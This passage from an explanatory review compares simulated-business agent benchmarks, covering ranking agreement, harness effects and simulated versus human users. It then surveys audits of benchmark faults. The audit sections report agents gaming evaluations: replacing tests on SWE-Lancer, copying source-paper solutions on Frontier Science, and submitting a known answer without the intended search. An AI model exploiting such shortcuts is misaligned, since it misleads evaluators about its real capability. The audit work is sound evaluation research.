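MerchantBench has the most detailed demand data, with a year of sales histories for 98,843 products from the Chinese wholesale marketplace 1688. E-Commerce Bench takes its products from a real platform and derives its demand formulas from an analysis of that platform's records. Business Arena combines real supplier listings with official retail statistics. For EcoGym's vending business, a language model made up the seasonal patterns and customers' price sensitivity.

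MerchantBench, like AutoVend, uses real sales records that show more about which products sell than about how customers respond to price. To predict sales at the agent's price $p$, it multiplies recorded demand by $(p/p_{\text{ref}})^{-\epsilon}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference price and $\epsilon$ is the product's elasticity.

The baselines also support different conclusions. MerchantBench's simple program checks its products daily, removes those that don't sell or have supplier problems, and refills the store from a market report. It beat 6 of the 16 combinations of model and harness. Three people with no e-commerce experience earned on average almost four times as much as the best combination. They earned more through volume, with 9,442 orders against at most 3,398 for any model, and their profit margin was lower than that of most models.

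Pan and colleagues used programs more informatively. For each of several skills, they compared a program that had the skill with one that neglected it and one that tried a shortcut. For example, a program that chose products using evidence about demand earned \$63,600 more than the better of two careless policies. These comparisons show that the simulation rewards the skill, though differences between language models might still come from something other than that skill.

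### Realism and a score that can be trusted

Pan and colleagues write that making a simulated market more realistic makes it harder to evaluate an agent's performance. Real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, but a simpler market leaves out much of what makes business difficult. Their simulation has hidden demand and 60 scripted competitors, but the agent works through structured tools and does not operate a real website or inbox.

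Chen and colleagues used explicit rules for almost everything in CEO-Bench because they thought a supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, could reward unrealistic promises. They also reduced the company's product to a single number for quality. According to The Decoder, they found no reliable way to evaluate qualitative changes. The agent can spend more on research, but it can't succeed by thinking of a better product.

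Fan and colleagues tried to keep conversation in E-Commerce Bench without letting it affect prices. A program sets every offer and concession, and a language model only puts them into words. The software rejects any deal whose price doesn't match the program's quote. But an agent has to recognise some frauds from what the supplier writes, and the wording varies from run to run, so this part of the test is still partly random.

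MerchantBench avoids the problem by leaving out negotiation. EcoGym allows only four or five kinds of action, so the difficulty lies in planning rather than in operating the tools. CoffeeBench, by contrast, lets the agents write whatever they like to one another, but its scores depend on how the other five agents behave. Each run also costs about \$124 in fees, which limited the researchers to three runs per model.

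### Do the simulations rank models alike?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If $n$ models appear on both benchmarks and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Nine models appear on both CEO-Bench and Business Arena. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 42, so $\rho = 1 - 252/720 = 0.65$.

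The table gives this correlation for every pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, calculated from their published results. For MerchantBench, it uses each model's average over the two harnesses. For Business Arena, it uses the order in which Pan and colleagues list the models' profiles, which runs from the best model to the worst.

| Benchmarks | Shared models | Rank correlation | Approximate 95 percent interval |
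|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench and Business Arena | 9 | 0.65 | −0.05 to 0.92 |
| CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench | 11 | 0.44 | −0.24 to 0.83 |
| E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena | 13 | 0.47 | −0.13 to 0.82 |
| MerchantBench and CEO-Bench | 6 | 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| MerchantBench and Business Arena | 6 | 0.60 | −0.44 to 0.95 |
| MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench | 6 | 0.37 | −0.65 to 0.91 |

All six correlations are positive, but the intervals are so wide that most pairs are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The correlations are also not independent, since they involve many of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both rank in the top three on CEO-Bench, E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena. This is the clearest agreement between the benchmarks, though it may only reflect the two models' general strength.

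Every other pair of benchmarks has too few models in common. CoffeeBench tested a newer generation of models and shares none with the other five. EcoGym shares two models with CEO-Bench and at most one with each of the rest.

### Chance, harness or capability?

Business Arena's averages are fairly repeatable. Pan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.944 for ten runs. E-Commerce Bench's published spreads imply a reliability of about 0.92 for five runs, or 0.81 without GPT-5.6 Sol, whose large lead raises the figure. If the two benchmarks measured exactly the same thing, the attenuation formula suggests a correlation of at least $\sqrt{0.944 \times 0.81} \approx 0.87$. The formula is only a rough guide for ranks, but the observed rank correlation of 0.47 is so much lower that luck between runs can't fully explain why the benchmarks rank models differently.

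Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for much of the difference, and without it the correlation rises to 0.73. It came first on Business Arena and fourteenth of 18 on E-Commerce Bench, where two of its five runs went bankrupt. Bad luck with bankruptcies can't explain its low rank. Even if the other three runs had earned the entire five-run total, they would have averaged only about 217,000 yuan, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.43 million.

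The rules of the two simulations may explain the difference. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent quickly and reinvested what it earned, so its total investment came to 199 percent of its starting capital. Business Arena counts unsold stock at 85 percent of its value, while E-Commerce Bench doesn't count it and holds back the money from each sale for nine days after shipping. Fast spending could therefore make a model rich in Business Arena and bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the rules.

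CEO-Bench's rankings are less certain because they use each model's best result from three runs, and those runs differed greatly. If GPT-5.5 ranked directly behind the three leading models, close to its place in the earlier results, the correlation with E-Commerce Bench would rise from 0.44 to 0.69.

The harness can also change a ranking. Shi, Tao and colleagues ran the same eight models on MerchantBench in ReAct, a minimal harness, and in Hermes, which adds planning, memory and code execution. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.52. For the six models also tested in Business Arena, the ReAct ranking matches Business Arena's exactly, but the Hermes ranking has a correlation of 0.37 with it. Most of the change comes from Qwen3.7-Max, which rose from sixth in ReAct to first in Hermes. Its three Hermes runs had a standard deviation equal to 55 percent of their average, so some of that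 rise may be luck.

EcoGym allows a cleaner comparison because the same team ran the same nine models in all three of its simulations. The rank correlations are 0.20 between vending and freelance work, 0.40 between vending and the platform, and −0.32 between freelance work and the platform. With only nine models, none of these differs reliably from zero. On the platform, the models in third to seventh place are within 80 users of one another, so their order is mostly chance.

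Some of the disagreement is probably real, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the platform and last at freelance work, where Gemini 3 Pro earned about eleven times as much. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, neither result is likely to be due to chance. The freelancer has to solve problems in programming, finance and law, while the platform operator picks one of four interventions a day and watches the effect. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other even if both last a simulated year.

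Repeating runs in the same simulated world can make a result more reliable without showing that it holds elsewhere. E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena each repeated their runs in a single world, with the same products and the same underlying demand. CEO-Bench used one random seed. Repeated runs show how much an agent's own behaviour varies, but a model that happens to favour the right products for that world will do well every time. Testing whether it would also do well in another market requires runs in several different worlds.

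### Similar failures, different scores

The models' habits carry over from one simulation to another more clearly than their ranks do. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly ran out of cash. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs on CEO-Bench and in two of its five on E-Commerce Bench, where it failed on day 17, before it had received any money from sales. In one Business Arena run it had no cash left by day 19 and about \$90,000 tied up in stock, but it could sell off the slow-moving goods, cut its advertising and carry on. GPT-5.5 ranked twelfth of 16, third of 18 and fifth of 15 on these benchmarks, so the same weakness hurt its results much more in some simulations than in others.

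Other models do too little. According to a summary posted with *MerchantBench*, agents may gradually stop acting, respond poorly to delayed feedback or use their notes to reinforce mistaken beliefs. The paper divides each day into two periods in which the agent can act, and measures inactivity by the smallest share of these periods the agent used in any month. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used only 11 percent in its worst month. On Business Arena, the same model invested only 22 percent of its starting capital.

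But an agent doesn't need steady activity to score well on MerchantBench. With Hermes, Qwen3.7-Max used only 22 percent of the periods in its worst month and still had the highest average of any combination. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol used 99 percent and earned about a third less. This is awkward for a benchmark meant to test long-term coherence, since an agent can leave its store alone for most of a month and still come first.

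Differences between models in bargaining and caution also carry over from one simulation to another. On E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81 percent of the available bargaining range and paid only 0.12 percent of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, better than any other model on both measures. Claude Opus 4.8 captured 66 percent and paid 5.4 percent of its spending to such suppliers. Andon Labs found the same contrast between the two models on Vending-Bench 2. The amounts lost to fraud vary a lot between runs, however.

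The final scores on Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench rank Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 in opposite orders. Opus 4.7 won on Vending-Bench 2, but on E-Commerce Bench it finished with 259,000 yuan and Fable 5 with 805,000. Fan and colleagues explain that fraud costs little in their simulation, because an inflated price can still fall within the range that honest suppliers charge, and a supplier that ships less than was ordered still delivers 60 to 70 percent of the goods. Careful buying therefore matters less in it than selling a lot. A model can show the same strength in two simulations and still rank differently, because that strength affects the score more in one than in the other.

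## Experiments that change the simulation and keep the model

Two simulated businesses differ in dozens of ways, so when they rank the same models differently, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. An experimenter can instead change one part of a single simulation, keep the same model, and measure how much the result changes. Backlund and Petersson did this by testing one model with three memory sizes. Other researchers have changed the format of an offer, the simulated customer or the harness, and some of these changes affected the results greatly.

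### Two rules for a hotel market

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, re-examined a promising result of their own. They had simulated hotel bookings between a seller agent and a buyer agent to test two rules that an online marketplace might impose. The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The conduct rule lets the seller require only the essential parts of a booking, so everything else, such as breakfast or a view, must be an optional extra.

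They judged each booking by three amounts. Buyer surplus is what the package is worth to the buyer, minus the price and minus the benefit the buyer could get elsewhere. Seller profit is the price minus the seller's cost. Welfare is the sum of the two. If the package is worth $V$ to the buyer, the price is $p$, the cost is $C$ and the alternative is worth $o$, then

$$\text{welfare} = (V - p - o) + (p - C) = V - C - o.$$

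The price cancels out. Suppose a room is worth 200 dollars to a guest and costs the hotel 120, and the guest could gain 30 dollars by booking elsewhere. Breakfast is worth 5 dollars to her and costs the hotel 15.

| Offer | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for \$150 | \$20 | \$30 | \$50 |
| Room for \$165 | \$5 | \$45 | \$50 |
| Room with compulsory breakfast for \$165 | \$10 | \$30 | \$40 |
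| Room for \$175, which the guest refuses | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

The higher price moves 15 dollars from the guest to the hotel and leaves welfare unchanged. Welfare falls when the package includes something that costs more than it is worth, or when the sale fails.

Zhu and Chang used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and had the same model play both sides for 30 imaginary buyers. In their first version, the two rules together appeared to raise average welfare by 87.4 units with the smallest model, 35.0 with the middle one and 28.8 with the largest.

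But the two conditions also differed in what the seller could offer and how the choice was made. Without the rules, the seller had to offer one package at one price, and the buyer could only accept or refuse it. With the rules, the seller listed a basic package and separately priced extras, and a program chose the combination that suited the buyer best. Some of the gain could have come from the longer menu and the better method of choosing. Zhu and Chang ran the simulation again with the same offer format and the same choice rule in both conditions.

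| Model size (parameters) | Original gain | Gain with the same format and choice rule | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The correction reduced the smallest model's gain by 80 units, the middle one's by 49 and the largest one's by 5. Larger models may be less affected by an awkward format, though three models are weak evidence for a trend.

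With the middle model, the rules now seem to do harm, since the interval excludes zero. Zhu and Chang do not draw that conclusion, partly because each buyer had only one conversation per condition. But the differences among the 30 buyers already include the randomness of their conversations, so the interval accounts for it. A better reason for caution is that the sign of the effect changes with the size of the model.

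### Repeating the luckiest conversations

The largest model kept most of its gain, but the gain came from very few buyers. With both rules, 27 of the 30 buyers booked a room, up from 23, and the extra bookings account for about three quarters of the improvement. The four buyers who gained most gained 251, 191, 270 and 204 units, or 916 in total. All 30 buyers together gained 714, so the other 26 lost about 8 units each on average.

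Zhu and Chang ran those four buyers three more times in each condition. The buyers' gains became 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135, and the average fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The largest of 30 noisy results are usually large partly by luck, so they tend to shrink when rerun, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Zhu and Chang also calculated the average for all 16 ways of attaching plus and minus signs to the four new gains. Half were at least as far from zero as 37.6, so chance could easily have produced this result.

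They had set the models' temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to a low 0.2. Even so, differences between repeated conversations accounted for about half of the variation in these runs.

### A seller that is supposed to want profit

The two rules are meant to restrain a seller that exploits what it learns about a buyer, so the simulation has to contain such a seller. To check that it does, Zhu and Chang gave the largest model three instructions and ran six conversations with each. The seller made an average profit of 25.8 units when told to be compliant, 57.5 when told to be self-interested, and 33.8 when put under explicit pressure to make a profit. Under pressure, it asked about five probing questions in six conversations, compared with one under the ordinary instruction, but it did not turn the answers into higher profit.

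Six conversations are too few to show that the stronger instruction lowers profit. But the expected rise in profit did not appear, so Zhu and Chang could not claim that their simulated seller pursued profit in the way assumed in the rules. The same doubt applies to the model that plays a wholesaler in Vending-Bench, since a model told to bargain may still do it badly.

Zhu and Chang then replaced the model with two programs whose behaviour they knew. The first is a greedy seller, which makes whichever offer earns it the most. In the example above, it would sell the room alone for 170 dollars, the most the guest would pay, and earn 50. With breakfast it could charge 175, but it would earn only 40. This seller takes the whole gain from the trade and still creates as much welfare as possible, so the rules could not raise welfare. Across 60 buyers, the rules raised buyer surplus by an average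 of 44.0 units, cut profit by 68.5 and lowered welfare by 24.5.

The second program forces buyers to take up to two extras that cost more than they are worth, like the breakfast. With this seller, the rules again raised buyer surplus by 44.0, but they cut profit by only 25.3 and raised welfare by 18.7. A report that gave only buyer surplus would make the two cases look identical. Both programs are unrealistic sellers meant to test the measurements, and they show that the welfare score can detect a benefit when one exists.

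### Invalid and inconclusive results

From this experience Zhu and Chang derive four conditions that a simulated market should meet before anyone draws a conclusion about a policy:

- Incentive validity: the agents respond to the goals they have been given, so a seller told to seek more profit behaves accordingly.
- Protocol isolation: the conditions differ only in the policy under test.
- Stochastic stability: the effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
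- Accounting completeness: the researchers report completed sales, buyer surplus, profit and welfare together, so that a transfer from one side to the other does not pass for a gain.

A known breach of either of the first two conditions makes the causal claim Invalid. If there is too little evidence to tell whether a condition holds, the claim is Inconclusive. The original hotel result is Invalid because the offer formats differed. The corrected version passes on isolation and accounting but is Inconclusive on incentives and stability. Neither verdict means the rules have no effect. Given the spread Zhu and Chang saw among the four repeated buyers, an experiment of that size would reliably detect only an average effect of about 181 units or more, nearly five times the effect they measured.

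The study is weak evidence about real marketplaces. Zhu and Chang used small models from one family and ran them in compressed form. One model playing both sides may also bargain less fiercely than two different models would. For 43 of the 60 buyers, the alternative had negative value, which made them unusually willing to accept an offer. With only two rounds of questions, sellers had little chance to extract information, so the information rule had little to prevent.

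### Simulated customers and human ones

Many benchmarks simulate only the customer. In the retail part of τ-bench, the customer service test, a language model plays a shopper who wants, for example, to exchange a keyboard. The agent has to make the right changes in the shop's database. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the shopper. Over 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when the shopper was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 percent when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the shopper were in between.

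Each figure is an average of three runs. The gap is almost 9 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 17 points. The true difference is probably smaller, because this is the widest of six possible gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at shopping, or its training data may have included the tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the shopper in 18 of the retail tasks, recruiting about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five runs succeeded when GPT-4o played both agent and shopper. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes the same substitution on 165 τ-bench tasks, including airline bookings, and notes that this isolates the effect of the user because the agent and the grading stay the same.

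The simulation underestimated the agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated shopper, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with participants. Ignoring the direction of the errors, the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. Because the errors partly cancelled out, the overall success rates were fairly close, at 50 percent in simulation and 45.2 percent with participants.

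Part of this is the winner's curse again, because five runs measure difficulty only roughly. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a task with $k$ successes in $n$ runs would have an expected rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate is 14 percent for no successes in five runs and 57 percent for three. On this assumption, the simulation still underestimates success on the hardest tasks, by about 17 points compared with 31 in the raw figures, and still overestimates it on the moderately hard ones, by about 18. Each error is calculated from only three tasks. Running the simulated shopper again on the chosen tasks would have made the assumption unnecessary.

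A single simulated shopper also cannot show how results differ between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people over 55, where the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second rate comes from only 22 participants. Differences between the countries were small enough to be due to chance.

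Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the simulated ones but only about 24 percent of the human ones. The human users more often misunderstood something or left part of the task undone. A developer who worked only from simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's mistakes and overlook its trouble with unclear requests. The human participants were more like customers than a language model is, but they were following written instructions about purchases they had never made. A customer with a real keyboard to return would presumably know better what she wanted.

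### One model in two harnesses

A harness can have a large effect on a model's score, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Agents in this benchmark play unfamiliar puzzle games and have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Their scores depend on how many actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in one and 99.9 percent in the other.

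The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
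| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The harness also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. Effort makes a large difference to scores in the first column and almost none in the second, where every score is close to the ceiling.

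OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how this can happen. It describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggling with the games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. They give no separate score for each change, so it is unclear which one helped more. OpenAI sells the service that includes these features, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its claim that they matter.

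ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as useful for different questions. The Provider Adapter figure is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own service, since that harness is closer to the system it would use. Comparing Astra with an earlier model or a competitor's requires scores from the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison uses Astra's score on the Standard harness, 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement, but 37 points of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

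A shared harness makes a comparison consistent but not necessarily neutral, because some models may manage better than others with only their own notes. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 81.2 percent in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists them in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, presumably using the providers' own features. The ranking depends on the harness, as it does on MerchantBench.

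ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built the software around it. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand for one of the games, scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. This is less of a concern with the Provider Adapter harness, which consists of general memory features and includes no strategies for the games. But ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that harness preserves. In the Standard harness, the model carries information forward in notes that an evaluator can inspect.

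If the construct is long-term coherence, it matters that the model has to keep track of the game by writing good notes in the Standard harness, while software does much of this in the other. The 99.9 percent is evidence about Astra together with that software, and a claim based on it should name both.

Harness effects also occur with physical robots. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median fell to 4 minutes.

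### Checks a designer can run

Scripted controls, like Pan and colleagues' programs in Business Arena, take the least compute of any check because they need no language model. For Vending-Bench, a designer could write a program that manages the business competently, then make it lose its record of unpaid orders on 10 or 25 percent of days. If its balance barely fell, the balance would be a poor measure of coherence. A second program that keeps all its records but always accepts the first price offered would show how much the score depends on bargaining.

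When a language model plays a supplier or customer, the designer can replace it with another model or with a program whose lowest price is known. If the agents' ranking changes, the original ranking depended partly on the model playing that role. Where people can take the role, even a small sample is useful. Caban recommends a statistic that checks whether success rates with simulated users are close to those with human users. An ordinary correlation would be perfect even if the simulation overstated every rate by 20 percentage points.

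A stronger instruction to seek profit should raise profit, while a rewording that leaves the task unchanged should have little effect on the score. Both tests need a comparison with repeated runs of the original prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated shopper to use fewer polite phrases, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They took this as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt, but if true success rates were spread evenly, about 11 would move in a second set of five runs with the same prompt. A more realistic prompt may not help either. Giving the shopper an Indian name and city brought its results closer to those of Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya made the match worse.

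Repeated runs show how much of a difference is chance, though repeating everything is an inefficient use of a budget. Suppose a designer tests a policy on $n$ simulated buyers, with $k$ conversations per buyer in each condition. If the policy's true effect varies between buyers with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and repeated conversations vary with variance $\sigma_g^2$, the variance of the estimated average effect is

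$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{2\sigma_g^2}{k}\right).$$

The four buyers that Zhu and Chang tested repeatedly suggest about 81 for $\sigma_b$ and 48 for $\sigma_g$, although four hand-picked buyers are a poor basis for either estimate. With these values and 120 conversations, testing 60 buyers once in each condition gives a standard error of about 14 units, while testing 20 buyers three times in each condition gives about 20 units. Zhu and Chang recommend at least three conversations per buyer in each condition, and a designer needs these repeats to learn which buyers a policy affects. To estimate only the average effect, it is better to repeat just enough buyers to measure the noise and use the remaining conversations for new buyers.

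## Audits of tasks, graders and transcripts

An audit checks whether agents earned their scores with the intended capability. Unlike an experiment that changes part of a simulation to learn how much the score depends on it, an audit leaves the benchmark as it is. Auditors may inspect the tasks and the grader, or read transcripts of completed runs. Recent audits found faults in most of the agent benchmarks they covered. Some faults raise scores and others lower them.

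### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language account of the project, counts 43 items in the checklist. The researchers drew the items from their experience building benchmarks, faults others had reported, and a study of 17 benchmarks used by leading AI companies.

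The first part of the checklist covers the tasks. An auditor checks, for example, that agents cannot access the answers, that nothing left over from one task affects the next, and that an automatic solver can complete the task. The second part covers grading, and its items depend on the grading method. If the grader compares text, the auditor checks whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. If the grader tests a program, the auditor checks whether the tests include unusual inputs. The third part covers what the designers publish, including known faults, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

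Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. They also ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and eight had weaknesses that their designers had not acknowledged.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes when the right answer is to refuse | An idle agent scores 38% |
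| τ-bench, retail tasks | The same | An idle agent scores 6% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can replace the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary too little | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The grader accepts some wrong or padded answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
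| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the designers wrote the grader | One agent's score 28 points too low |

An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent on the airline tasks, but an agent that never answered a customer would have scored higher. The score is therefore not evidence that the GPT-4o agent could deal with a third of customers' requests.

The table combines different kinds of effects. The 31 points for KernelBench are an error that had already occurred, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an earlier team had reported as correct. The 100 percent for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by replacing the tests, and the researchers do not claim that any published score came from this. The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks are 28 percent of the 46 in that section, so the agent could have lost 28 points only if it had completed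 all 13.

A benchmark's total on the checklist is a poor guide to how misleading its scores are, so the list of faults and their measured effects is more useful. UIUC Kang Lab, a research group at the University of Illinois, gives SWE-Lancer 80 out of 100 for task validity on the project's website, because an agent's ability to replace the tests counts as only one failed item. τ-bench gets 100 for task validity, apparently because the auditors recorded the idle agent's success as a grading fault, although their paper also uses that success as an example of poor task validity.

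### Which faults have developers repaired?

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a command in a log but did not check that the database had carried it out. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, agents also passed the check for another type of attack with suspicious consistency. The researchers found and closed an unintended route to the target, and success rates fell by 10 points.

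The project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, announces patches for the flaw that let the idle agent succeed on τ-bench and for the 13 broken OSWorld tasks. But τ-bench had other faults. A Princeton University leaderboard reports, in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and it offers a cleaned set of the other 26. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the excluded tasks had wrong answer keys, and others had a "correct" answer that broke the airline's policy. The third version of τ-bench, released in March 2026, includes more than 75 corrections based on an analysis in *SABER* (2025), a study of how to prevent agents' most damaging mistakes.

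In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, published repairs to 28 tasks. Several had never been solved by any agent, but after the repairs no task in the benchmark remained unsolved. This fits Anthropic's advice that a task is probably broken if a strong model fails it on every attempt.

Repairs make a benchmark more accurate, but scores from before and after a repair cannot be compared directly. An agent that scored 60 percent before the repair might score 70 percent afterwards without any change in the model. To measure progress, developers have to run the older models again on the repaired tasks.

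### From a shortcut to a misleading score

A fault in a benchmark does not show that any particular agent benefited from it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks for evidence that agents had benefited from such faults. It audits protocol validity, which fails when an agent can get a high score without the intended capability.

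One paper traces a misleading score through three steps, which it calls Expose, Exploit and Mislead. The benchmark makes a shortcut available, the agent uses it, and the grader awards credit that people interpret as evidence of the intended capability.

One of their examples comes from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. The agent had to find a small sorting network for 16 numbers, which is a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any 16 numbers by swapping pairs that are in the wrong order. According to the task description, a network with 60 comparisons was already known. Its design is public, and the agent submitted it and got full marks. An engineer who needed a sorting network would sensibly do the same, but the task was meant to test whether an agent could search for a good one, and the transcript contained no search.

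In another AutoLab task, the agent could have read off the expected results of a database operation and submitted them. It wrote a working program instead, so its score was not misleading despite the available shortcut. A score can also mislead when the agent has used no shortcut. On WildClawBench, which tests long everyday tasks, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The grader gave its empty submission full marks.

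To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues compare the score obtained through the shortcut with the score on the same task without it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

They call $G$ the Mislead gap. If an agent scores 0.9 with access to a published answer and 0.5 when it has to work the answer out, the gap is 0.4. Getting the second score requires a separate run or some other fair comparison. Without one, an auditor can show that a shortcut earned credit but not how much the agent would have scored without it.

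### How often agents use shortcuts

The rates in the audit range from 0 to 67 percent, but Shao and colleagues selected transcripts in different ways.

| Benchmark | Transcripts | With a finding | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Successful runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | One per task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Already suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Already suspicious |
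| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% | |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 9.4% | Already suspicious |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 8.7% | |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | Already suspicious |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 5.7% | Already suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0% | Internal test |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | |
| Four other internal tests | 681 | 0% | |

The rates for transcripts that were already suspicious do not measure how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks as a whole. The low rates for the internal tests also need independent confirmation, because the tests appear to belong to Tencent, where several of the auditors work.

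Even the two highest rates measure different things. On AutoLab, 24 of the 36 tasks had a shortcut, but the agent did the work properly in several of them. On Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks, the 67 percent refers to successful runs whose scores the auditors judged misleading. Most of those agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 283 of 480 runs on Frontier Science, or 59 percent, but 65 percent of those successes had misleading scores. If the runs with misleading scores counted as failures, its success rate would be about 21 percent. The rate for Kimi K2.6, the other model tested, would fall from 44 to 13 percent. These adjusted rates, calculated from the published counts, are probably too low, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to derive it.

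Shao and colleagues report Mislead gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in five cases, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. They chose these cases because a comparison score was available, so the gaps can't be used to estimate average inflation on any benchmark. The gap of 1.00 comes from the empty summary. EdgeBench's developers had reported the scores behind two more of the gaps on that benchmark, and Shao and colleagues built a fourth case to test their method.

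The smallest gap, 0.447, comes from Frontier Science. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe the rest as runs on the same tasks that did not draw on the source. The comparison covers only a hand-labelled subset of runs, so the gap for the whole benchmark could be different.

### When a language model is the auditor

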